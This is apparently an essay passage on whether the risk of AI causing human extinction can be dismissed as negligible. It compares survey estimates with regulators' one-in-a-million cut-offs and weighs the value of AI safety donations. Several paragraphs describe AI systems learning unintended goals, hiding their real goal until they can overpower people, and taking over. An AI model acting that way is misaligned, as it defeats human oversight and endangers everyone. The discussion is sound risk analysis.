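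Kent replies that critics should give specific examples of worthwhile activities that a strict limit would prevent. He argues that physicists could have substantially lowered the upper bounds on the risk from RHIC with more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments. Kent thinks we have to accept that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen. He also wants society to agree on risk limits well before anyone proposes a risky experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

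This reply underestimates the difficulty. To show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, physicists would need to be almost as confident in their argument as Monton's threshold requires, and further preliminary experiments are unlikely to give them that confidence. Taken literally, the limit could forbid any experiment if someone has proposed a coherent way it could cause a disaster, even one that nearly every expert thinks is impossible.

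Kent allows one argument for exceeding his limit, which is that the benefits could outweigh the risk. Basic research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the small probability of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. An expected-value maximiser would weigh that possibility against the risk of extinction and might approve an experiment that exceeds Kent's limit. Someone who defended the experiment in this way could no longer call the risk negligible, and would have to argue that the research was worth the risk.

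## Estimates of AI extinction risk set against regulators' cut-offs

The physicists who reviewed the particle colliders mostly argued that a disaster could not happen. Many advanced AI researchers won't make that claim about their field, and some put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more.

They worry mainly about losing control. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the system may learn some other goal that earns the same rewards. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe a system that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the system had learned to go right, not to get the coin. Such a mistake does little harm while people can switch the system off. A far more capable system might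 hide its real goal until it and others like it were powerful enough to defeat any human response.

### Current estimates

The largest survey, from October 2023, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%. The models agreed much more closely than the researchers did, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because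 they have probably learned from published polls like this one.

The newest expert forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, date from May and June 2026. They concern an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which is less severe than extinction. The institute asked its panel to suppose either slow progress, with AI only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work.

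Two smaller groups show how much the estimate depends on who gives it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. These people had chosen to attend, and they were much more worried than the researchers.

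| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | the same | 2100 | 10% |
| Sceptics in the group of 22 | existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
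| Concerned experts in the group of 22 | the same | 2100 | 20% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | extinction or severe disempowerment | no date | 40–60% |

Individual researchers' estimates vary even more. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01%.

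In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

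An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but he would consider it terrible even if everyone survived, because humans would no longer govern themselves. His coin-flip estimate is therefore not a probability of extinction, and comparing it with a limit on deaths also requires an estimate of how many people a takeover would kill.

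### From extinction to individual risk

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens while they are alive. If the chance of extinction over the next seventy years is 1%, a child who would otherwise live that long has an added lifetime risk of death of 1%, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million limit in the cancer rules. It is also above the level of about 4 in 1,000 at which the agencies that Travis and colleagues studied always acted, even when they expected few deaths in total.

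| Chance that AI kills everyone within a lifetime | Multiple of one in a million | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 800 million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80 million |
| 0.12% | 1,200 | 9.6 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 8 |

The first two columns show extinction only as a risk to each individual, like cancer, with no allowance for everybody dying at once. Even so, any probability of extinction above one in a million exceeds the limit.

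Few of the published estimates are for extinction alone, so most need converting before they can go in this table. The researchers' 5% includes futures in which humans survive without power, but extinction would have to make up only 1/50,000 of that total for its probability to be as low as one in a million. The expert panel's forecasts are for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If AI progress is slow, the panel puts the chance of this at 2%, which gives the average person a risk of at least 0.2%, or 2,000 times the cancer limit. If progress is rapid, the average person's risk is at least 1%. Under Christiano's 50% estimate, that risk would be below one in a million only if the average person's chance of dying in a takeover were less than 1 in 500,000.

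If every catastrophe the sceptics had in mind were fatal to everyone, their figure of 0.12% would be slightly above even the workplace level of 1 in 1,000. Spread over the years to 2100, it is about 1 in 64,000 a year. In Britain, that is between the "broadly acceptable" and intolerable levels for members of the public, a range in which an operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. So people can be very sceptical about AI extinction and still believe in a risk that regulators would not ignore. LeCun's figure is only an upper bound, so his actual estimate could be below one in a million.

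If someone estimates the risk at just below one in a million, many agencies would disregard it as an individual risk, but the population risk would be almost 8,000 expected deaths. At the $6 million per life in Adler's example, preventing those deaths would be worth about $48 billion. In the study by Travis and colleagues, the main explanation for inaction was that the population risk was insignificant, which an agency could hardly say of a risk this large.

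Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can reply that a one-in-a-million extinction risk will almost certainly kill nobody, unlike a chemical that independently imposes the same risk on each person in a large population. Regulators set stricter limits for larger industrial accidents, which suggests they would still count the extinction risk, but they didn't design those limits for extinction.

### Who has to show that the risk is small

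Regulators' cut-offs can impose a demand as well as provide an excuse. A packaging company that wants the FDA's exemption has to ask for it and supply the evidence. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable before it may sell the aircraft. Neither can succeed by observing that nobody has proved its product dangerous. (American workplace law is different, because OSHA must first show that a risk is significant.)

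Someone who uses the one-in-a-million limit from such a regime to defend AI development should also accept this requirement. The developer would then have to show that its system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing a given person, which would be extremely hard at present. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system. And as with the colliders, the possibility of a flaw in the safety argument could push the risk above the limit, however small the developer calculated it to be.

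OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting the burden. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument used in other dangerous industries. But OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration, and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

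AI development doesn't qualify for the FAA exception that lets manufacturers leave out a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it won't occur. Whatever the true risk from AI is, many knowledgeable, experienced people think that a catastrophe could well occur.

Regulators don't always ban something when its risk can't be shown to fall below a cut-off. A packaging chemical without the exemption can still be approved through an ordinary petition. For AI, this precedent supports fully examining the risk, and perhaps the benefits, before a developer goes ahead. The aviation precedent is stricter, because an aircraft may not fly unless its maker can show that it is safe enough.

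### Proposed limits, and the rules in force

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants companies to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. Over seventy years this adds up to 0.7 in a million, just below the lifetime limit in the cancer rules. If losing control meant extinction, Russell's limit would therefore protect each person about as well as a cancer rule does, but it would be barely stricter to account for everyone else dying too. It would allow 80 expected deaths a year. The "asteroid test" for colliders is ten times stricter, and Kent's limit for people alive now is ten million times stricter.

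Russell's limit is thus quite moderate compared with other limits on extinction risk, but current estimates are far above it. Christiano's estimate of 10% for the next year, which also concerns loss of control, is ten million times Russell's limit.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had earlier estimated the risk from accelerators with Bostrom, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. It is named after the physicist Compton, who reportedly set a limit of three in a million for the first atomic test. Tegmark asked only for a calculation, so a company could comply even if it arrived at a probability that nobody would accept.

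No AI law, code of practice or company framework in force in December 2026 appears to set a maximum probability of such a disaster. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies to define their own tiers of risk and to explain when they will accept one. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both that code and California's law on frontier AI, sorts models by what they can do. In the highest tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and nobody can reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI says most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory.

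Before releasing a model, OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers the scale and probability of harm, but its criteria don't include a numerical probability. It decides whether a model has reached a given tier partly by "holistic judgment". OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which resembles the burden of proof in other industries. This is a cautious assumption about what a model can do, but OpenAI still judges for itself how much risk to accept.

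The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Britain's limit for accidents that kill 50 people also sets a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article about a panel that assessed AI risks in late 2025, notes that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That chance, about 2% a year, would be about a hundred times the British limit even if the catastrophe killed only 50 people.

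*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes practical safeguards. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when its staff use them, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each of these may well lower the risk, but an outsider cannot tell from them how low the risk is or how low it has to be.

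AI companies have not said how small a probability they will ignore, as a regulator does when it treats one in a million as negligible. Without such a number, nobody can tell whether a company has discounted a small probability, accepted a large one because of the benefits, or not formed a view, so current AI practice can't serve as another precedent for the argument from regulatory practice.

### Judgements without frequencies

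One could object that all these comparisons mix two kinds of probability. As Adler observed, agencies' numerical limits on individual risk use frequencies, but there is no record of how often superhuman AI systems kill people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. If so, a limit designed for measured hazards may not apply to AI at all, and could not be used to show that the risk is either unacceptable or negligible.

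Survey evidence gives this objection some force. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of its survey of AI researchers acknowledges that respondents are sensitive to how a question is framed. Members of the public can be far more sensitive. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds. The regulators' cut-off of one in a million lies between the two, so the question's format determined whether the typical answer fell above or below it.

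However, the hazards that regulators deal with are less well measured than the objection implies. For example, the EPA's two estimates of ethylene oxide's potency differed by a factor of about 60. The gap between the sceptics' and the concerned experts' estimates of AI risk in the group of 22 was larger, at a factor of about 170. Toxicologists can also draw on animal experiments, while AI forecasters often have only arguments. But both toxicologists and AI forecasters are estimating how a poorly understood process will behave outside the conditions in which anyone has observed it.

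The economists John Kay and Mervyn King take the objection further. They believe that describing catastrophes, including "our subjection to robots", in terms of probabilities is misleading, and that we can only tell stories about them. Phillips-Robins replies that officials can't avoid the question, because choosing to do nothing is a bet that the costs of acting would exceed the benefits. Similarly, a pedestrian at a crossing may refuse to state the probability of being hit but still has to cross or wait.

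This reply shows that officials must give the danger *some* weight, but not that they have a number precise enough to compare with one in a million. A government that spends nothing on AI safety might think the risk tiny, or think it large but impossible to reduce, and we couldn't tell which from its inaction. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could be induced to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks whether anyone would consider acting on it.

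Still, the objection weakens the case for ignoring the risk more than the case for reducing it. A cut-off justifies ignoring a risk only if the probability is below it, and no one can claim that if there is no meaningful probability. People worried about AI can no longer claim that the risk is 10,000 times too high, but they have other reasons for caution. There is a described mechanism for it, for example, and many informed people take it seriously. The FDA is similarly cautious about packaging chemicals with a suspicious structure.

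Phillips-Robins recommends that US agencies not ignore a catastrophic risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold, and that each relevant agency report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field. The reports would include experts' estimates, the uncertainty around them, and plans to reduce the risks. When an analysis depends heavily on a low probability of an enormous loss, Phillips-Robins wants officials to make a plausible case in words as well as provide the numbers, so agencies would not have to act on every story about the end of the world.

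Part of the reason is statistical, since a specific estimate that is very uncertain should count for less and general experience for more. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be true, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the evaluation. A sceptic could apply this to AI, since people have predicted doom from many new technologies and humanity is still here, although it would have to be for anyone to look back. That is a fair reason to lower the researchers' 5%, perhaps by a lot. But lowering it to one in a million would mean dividing it by 50,000, and a few centuries of experience with modern technology can't justify that large a reduction.

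Phillips-Robins also rejects the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids any option with a possible catastrophic outcome. AI might help cure the worst diseases, so forbidding it could also have terrible consequences. Phillips-Robins instead prefers cost-benefit analysis, which has no special rule for small probabilities.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

Shulman and Thornley argue that this standard government tool already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They want to avoid relying on longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves particular concern. One well-known longtermist argument counts all the people who would never exist if humanity died out, so it can require extreme sacrifices now for a minuscule reduction in the risk. Voters would reject such sacrifices, and conclusions like this make people look for a way to ignore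 tiny probabilities. Shulman and Thornley count only the present generation and begin with probabilities that are not tiny.

1. They take estimates for the next hundred years from Toby Ord, one of the writers of *Probing the Improbable*. These are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
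2. If the risk is the same in every decade, this comes to about 1.85% per decade.
3. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of up to nine billion. An average person's risk is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%.
4. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which leaves each with a risk of about 1% over the next decade. That is about ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

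Applying the same method to AI alone gives about 0.6% per decade. This figure is less reliable than the others. Ord's 10% is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include a takeover that most people survive, whereas the third step assumes that at least five billion people die. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, but they reply that their conclusions often require only that a risk exceed some low value.

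A rough calculation illustrates how low that value can be. If a programme lowered each American's risk over the decade by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, it would save 34,000 expected lives among 340 million people, worth $204 billion at $6 million each. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, spread evenly over the decades and with the same assumption about the share of people killed, gives each American a risk from AI of about 1 in 10,000 per decade. Lowering that by a hundredth would save 340 expected lives, worth about $2 billion, not counting anyone outside the United States.

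Governments would need a much better estimate of how much a given measure reduces the risk before they could rely on such sums. If the measure slowed AI down, they would also have to subtract the value lost by delaying medicines and other benefits. These are ordinary difficulties in cost-benefit analysis, and an official can dispute every number in the calculation without treating any probability as zero.

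## One project's small share in reducing AI extinction risk

A government with billions to spend might noticeably lower the risk that AI causes human extinction, but a single donor or researcher can lower it only by a minute amount. Someone can therefore accept that the danger is serious and still think their own contribution is too unlikely to matter.

### The danger, the programme and the donation

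People who argue about this often confuse three probabilities: that AI kills everyone, that a large programme prevents it, and that one contribution makes the difference. Kosonen gives deliberately cautious figures for all three. Kosonen assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years and that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk. The work would then have a 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every dollar does equal good, a $10,000 donation has a hundred-thousandth of that effect, or a 1 in 10 billion chance. The table treats the catastrophe as extinction.

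| Event | Illustrative probability | Compared with one in a million | Expected lives among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times higher | 8 million lost |
| A $1 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times higher | 80,000 saved |
| A $10,000 donation prevents it | 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 times lower | 0.8 saved |

A one-in-a-million cut-off would exclude only the donation. Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would also exclude the programme. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would exclude neither, and a donation would have to be less than five cents to fall below it.

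*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* discusses how likely the danger itself is. Its writer asked people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction is within a decade, and they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%. The essay points out that people reason about 10% chances all the time. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the danger far-fetched, but it doesn't answer a donor who accepts the 10% and doubts that $10,000 will change anything. Even if the risk is 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, the donation's chance of preventing extinction rises only to 1 in 200 million.

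At the same rate, $100 million buys a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. A donor who gives more than that has a chance above the cut-off, unless they treat each $10,000 grant as a separate decision. Kosonen also allows that people who work on the problem directly may have a large enough chance to count.

A donor can prefer another cause without discounting small probabilities. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about 2.5 lives, roughly three times the 0.8 expected lives in the table for the AI donation. An expected-value maximiser who used these figures and counted only people now alive would therefore give to the malaria charity. With the researchers' 5%, the AI donation would be better, saving 40 expected lives.

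### Added risk and small reductions

De minimis tests apply to the risk that a hazard adds, such as how much a chemical raises someone's chance of cancer. The donor's 1 in 10 billion is a reduction in a risk that is far above the cut-off.

Regulators seem to apply cut-offs to reductions in risk much less often. The closest example is probably the NRC's screening of proposed safety improvements, in which the agency may drop a slight improvement before doing a full cost-benefit analysis. But an official who maximises expected value might also decide that a slight improvement to a reactor isn't worth analysing.

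A general cut-off for risk reductions would conflict with ordinary safety rules. Suppose a British factory exposes a neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, ten times the "broadly acceptable" level. Eighteen available safeguards would each remove a risk of 1 in 2 million, and together they would bring the total down to 1 in a million. An inspector who ignored every reduction smaller than 1 in a million would reject all eighteen, leaving the neighbour in as much danger as before. The actual rules require every safeguard that is reasonably practicable. As Lewis observes, airlines also keep many precautions that each prevent very few crashes, although airlines face the same risks repeatedly.

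So a donor can't cite the regulators' cut-offs as a reason to ignore a small reduction. But the safety rules don't prove that the donor should give, because a regulator can require all eighteen safeguards, while a donor can't make anyone else contribute.

### A billion missiles

In Chappell's asteroid case, a billion people each have a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the Earth, and nobody is in charge of all the missiles. In Rethink Priorities' account of the case, all these people ignore probabilities below 1 in 100 million.

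Suppose that each missile costs $1,000. The first one saves eight expected lives. The last saves about three, because there is a 63% chance that another has already hit the asteroid. If everyone fires, they save about five billion expected lives for $1 trillion, or roughly $200 per life. Yet each discounter keeps the $1,000, even if none of them is selfish or mistaken about the facts.

If eleven neighbours formed a club and decided together, their joint chance would be about 1 in 91 million, which is above the cut-off, so the club would fire its missiles. Humanity's survival could then depend on whether people bought their missiles individually or in groups.

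Chappell thinks people may still ignore Pascal's mugger, because that tiny probability reflects doubt about whether the mugger could pay, while a missile has a known chance of working. AI safety work falls in between. Researchers can describe how it might prevent a disaster, but nobody has measured its chance of success. In a comment on Lewis's essay, a reader describes estimating the effect of a year's work by multiplying five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

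A project might also hasten an AI catastrophe, and Rethink Priorities warns against counting only the chance that it averts one. Suppose a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9 in 10 billion chance of causing it. The net reduction in risk is then 1 in 100 billion, and the donation saves 0.08 expected lives instead of 0.8. Someone who maximises expected value has to take the possibility of harm as seriously as someone who discounts tiny probabilities does.

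### Counting what a group achieves

Kosonen calls the missile case an Each-We Dilemma, Parfit's name for a situation where each person does better by a theory's standards but the group does worse. Even altruists who all accept the same moral theory can face such dilemmas.

A discounter who ignores only improbable outcomes must still count the benefit of the donation to AI safety. The probability of extinction is about 0.1% whether or not the donor gives, so extinction stays in the calculation and the slight reduction in its probability counts. To ignore the donation, the discounter must instead sort the possibilities by what the donation would change: extinction happens either way, the donation prevents it, or it doesn't happen either way. The discounter can then drop the possibility that the donation prevents extinction, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

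This method can lead to circular preferences. Kosonen's example has an unrealistically high threshold of 2%, which keeps the numbers simple.

| Option | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |

Pure AI safety beats the malaria charity because it lowers the risk by two percentage points, which is not below the threshold. The malaria charity beats mixed AI safety because the discounter ignores a difference of one point, and the charity saves two lives rather than one. Mixed AI safety beats pure AI safety because the difference in risk is again one point, and mixed AI safety saves a life.

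Kosonen considers a remedy called Collective Difference-Making, under which people should take account of others' choices and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The missile owners would then fire. Donors to AI safety who together give $1 billion have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so with a threshold of 1 in a million they would not ignore that chance.

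The remedy doesn't oblige anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so even if a vast crowd paid him, the chance of anybody receiving the happy days would remain tiny. Missiles are different because each one's chance of success is independent of the others'. AI safety projects may be partly independent, but many of them could fail together if they share a mistaken assumption. The group's chance of success should therefore be estimated separately, because adding up the individual chances could exaggerate it.

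Kosonen discusses several possible reasons for one person to care what a group could achieve. One is that a group may have reasons to act that give each member a reason to do their part. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that a vote can help to elect a candidate even if it isn't decisive, as long as the result is still open when the voter casts it. Another reason comes from evidential decision theory, on which people should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If you resemble the other missile owners, your firing is evidence that they will fire too.

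Collective Difference-Making has to specify whose choices count, and it is unclear whether to include those of children, animals or possible aliens. If everyone's choices count, whether you should fire could depend on whether people in a distant galaxy face similar choices, though nothing they do affects your planet. If only the choices of people on Earth count, the conflict can reappear between planets. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own approaching asteroid and one defence system that will probably miss. If every planet ignores its small chance of hitting its asteroid, they all perish, although at least one would probably have survived if they had all tried.

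It is also unclear whether other people have to act or only have to face a similar choice. This matters to a donor who suspects that others will never give the remaining $999,990,000.

Kosonen concludes that discounting does not undermine longtermism, here meaning the view that the far future matters most morally. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, donors are not permitted to ignore their small chances. If it is implausible, discounters cannot escape Each-We Dilemmas, which makes discounting itself implausible. The second half of this argument is less secure, because a discounter could accept some bad collective results in order to avoid fanaticism, just as some expected-value maximisers accept fanaticism in order to keep their own theory.

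The conclusion also depends on assumptions about the world. The risk from AI must be above the discounter's threshold, $1 billion must achieve roughly what Kosonen supposes, and the future must be large enough even if discounters ignore improbable scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds. By her calculation, the case for AI safety requires humanity to have an expected lifespan of at least 265 years, compared with 600 million years for asteroid detection, which lowers extinction risk far less per dollar.

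### When cautious theories agree with expected value

Tarsney's permissive view allows people to refuse to pay the mugger, but Tarsney still thinks that altruists should often back long shots. Saving 100 million people is a million times as good as saving 100, so it is the better bet if it is less than a million times as hard. Huge successes do happen. By one estimate, Norman Borlaug's work on crops saved more than a billion people from starvation.

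In Tarsney's example for biotechnology, the risk of extinction by 2100 is 1%, biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it, and spending $250 billion would remove 1% of that tenth. Each dollar then lowers the risk by 4 in 10¹⁷. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, each dollar saves four of them in expectation.

Tarsney argues that even a more cautious theory often can't reject such a bet. The argument depends on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Many theories, including tail discounting and expected utility theory with a ceiling, forbid choosing a dominated option.

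Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a tiny chance *p* of saving an astronomical number. If you compare only these outcomes, the long shot doesn't dominate, because the safe option is much more likely to save at least one life. But the total value of the world also depends on things you can't affect and are extremely uncertain about, such as how well past people and animals lived. Let *S* be the spread of plausible totals, measured in human lives. Saving one life raises the chance that the total reaches a given level by only about 1/*S*, while the long shot raises it by about *p*. If *p* is greater than 1/*S*, the long shot can dominate, provided that it could save enough lives and extreme totals aren't too improbable.

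Of the two $10,000 donations, the malaria donation saves 2.5 lives, so the AI donation needs a probability above 2.5/*S* to dominate. If past animals count and *S* is 100 trillion lives, that threshold is 1 in 40 trillion. The AI donation's probability of 1 in 10 billion easily exceeds this, and would do so even if only one in a hundred of the futures it might save turned out to be astronomically good. If only past humans count and *S* is ten billion, the threshold is 1 in 4 billion, and the AI donation no longer dominates.

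The choice between malaria nets and AI safety can therefore depend on how uncertain you are about the welfare of long-dead animals, which many donors will find hard to believe. Someone who discounts tiny probabilities and looks only at the difference a donation makes can avoid this by rejecting stochastic dominance, but that is a serious drawback in a theory of rational choice.

Tarsney thinks cautious people may sometimes depart from expected value. For example, at any moment you might be carrying a deadly new pathogen without symptoms. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require you to give up restaurants and concerts for life to avoid a minute risk of causing extinction. Tarsney's view allows you to go out, because the reduction in risk from staying home is too small compared with the sacrifice.

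### How much a safer century is worth

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, instead disputes how much good success would do. Like many longtermists, Thorstad counts future people and adds up the value of their lives. Thorstad keeps the argument separate from any objection to tiny probabilities.

One target of criticism is a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If the Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, then lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million seems to save 100 million of them. But all those people will live only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require making every century about 100,000 times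 safer, and people today have little control over the risks of the distant future.

Thorstad also objects that such calculations ignore background risk, the danger from everything a project doesn't address. Suppose the total risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, it will last about 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. The table applies this formula to the $10,000 donation, using Kosonen's figure of roughly 14 billion lives per century.

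| Total risk per century | Expected lives at stake this century | Expected lives saved by the donation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 trillion | 1,400 |
| 1% | 1.4 trillion | 140 |
| 20% | 70 billion | 7 |

A high total risk makes preventing one catastrophe less valuable, because another will probably follow before long. At a total risk of 20%, the donation still saves more lives than the malaria charity's 2.5. If $1 billion of safety work is only a third as effective as Kosonen assumes, the malaria charity saves more.

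In Thorstad's biosecurity example, the corrections often reverse the ranking. The original estimates of the cost of saving a year of life ran from about 13 cents to $1,600. With both corrections and a total risk of 20% per century, they run from $250 to $3.1 million, while the best global health programmes cost about $100. With a total risk of 1%, biosecurity still costs less than those programmes under the most favourable model. Thorstad adds that many calculations neglect population dynamics, including the possibility that the human population may shrink well below its present size.

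Longtermists can reply that the risk may be high now but fall permanently once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes matters, given how uncertain we are about the future. Suppose there is a 1% chance that surviving this century leads to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. The donation then saves 10¹⁶ × 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 10,000 expected lives, 4,000 times as many as the malaria charity. A sceptic may answer that a speculative claim doesn't deserve a probability of 1% just because nobody has refuted it.

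Of these objections to the donation, only the claim that its chance of success is too small to count depends on discounting small probabilities. Someone who counts every probability can still worry that the project will backfire or achieve less than its supporters expect, and can accept all of Thorstad's corrections. Discounting could also matter in the reply to Thorstad, because although a 1% chance of a vast future is well above any regulator's cut-off, the chance that the donation prevents extinction and a vast future follows is only 1 in a trillion.
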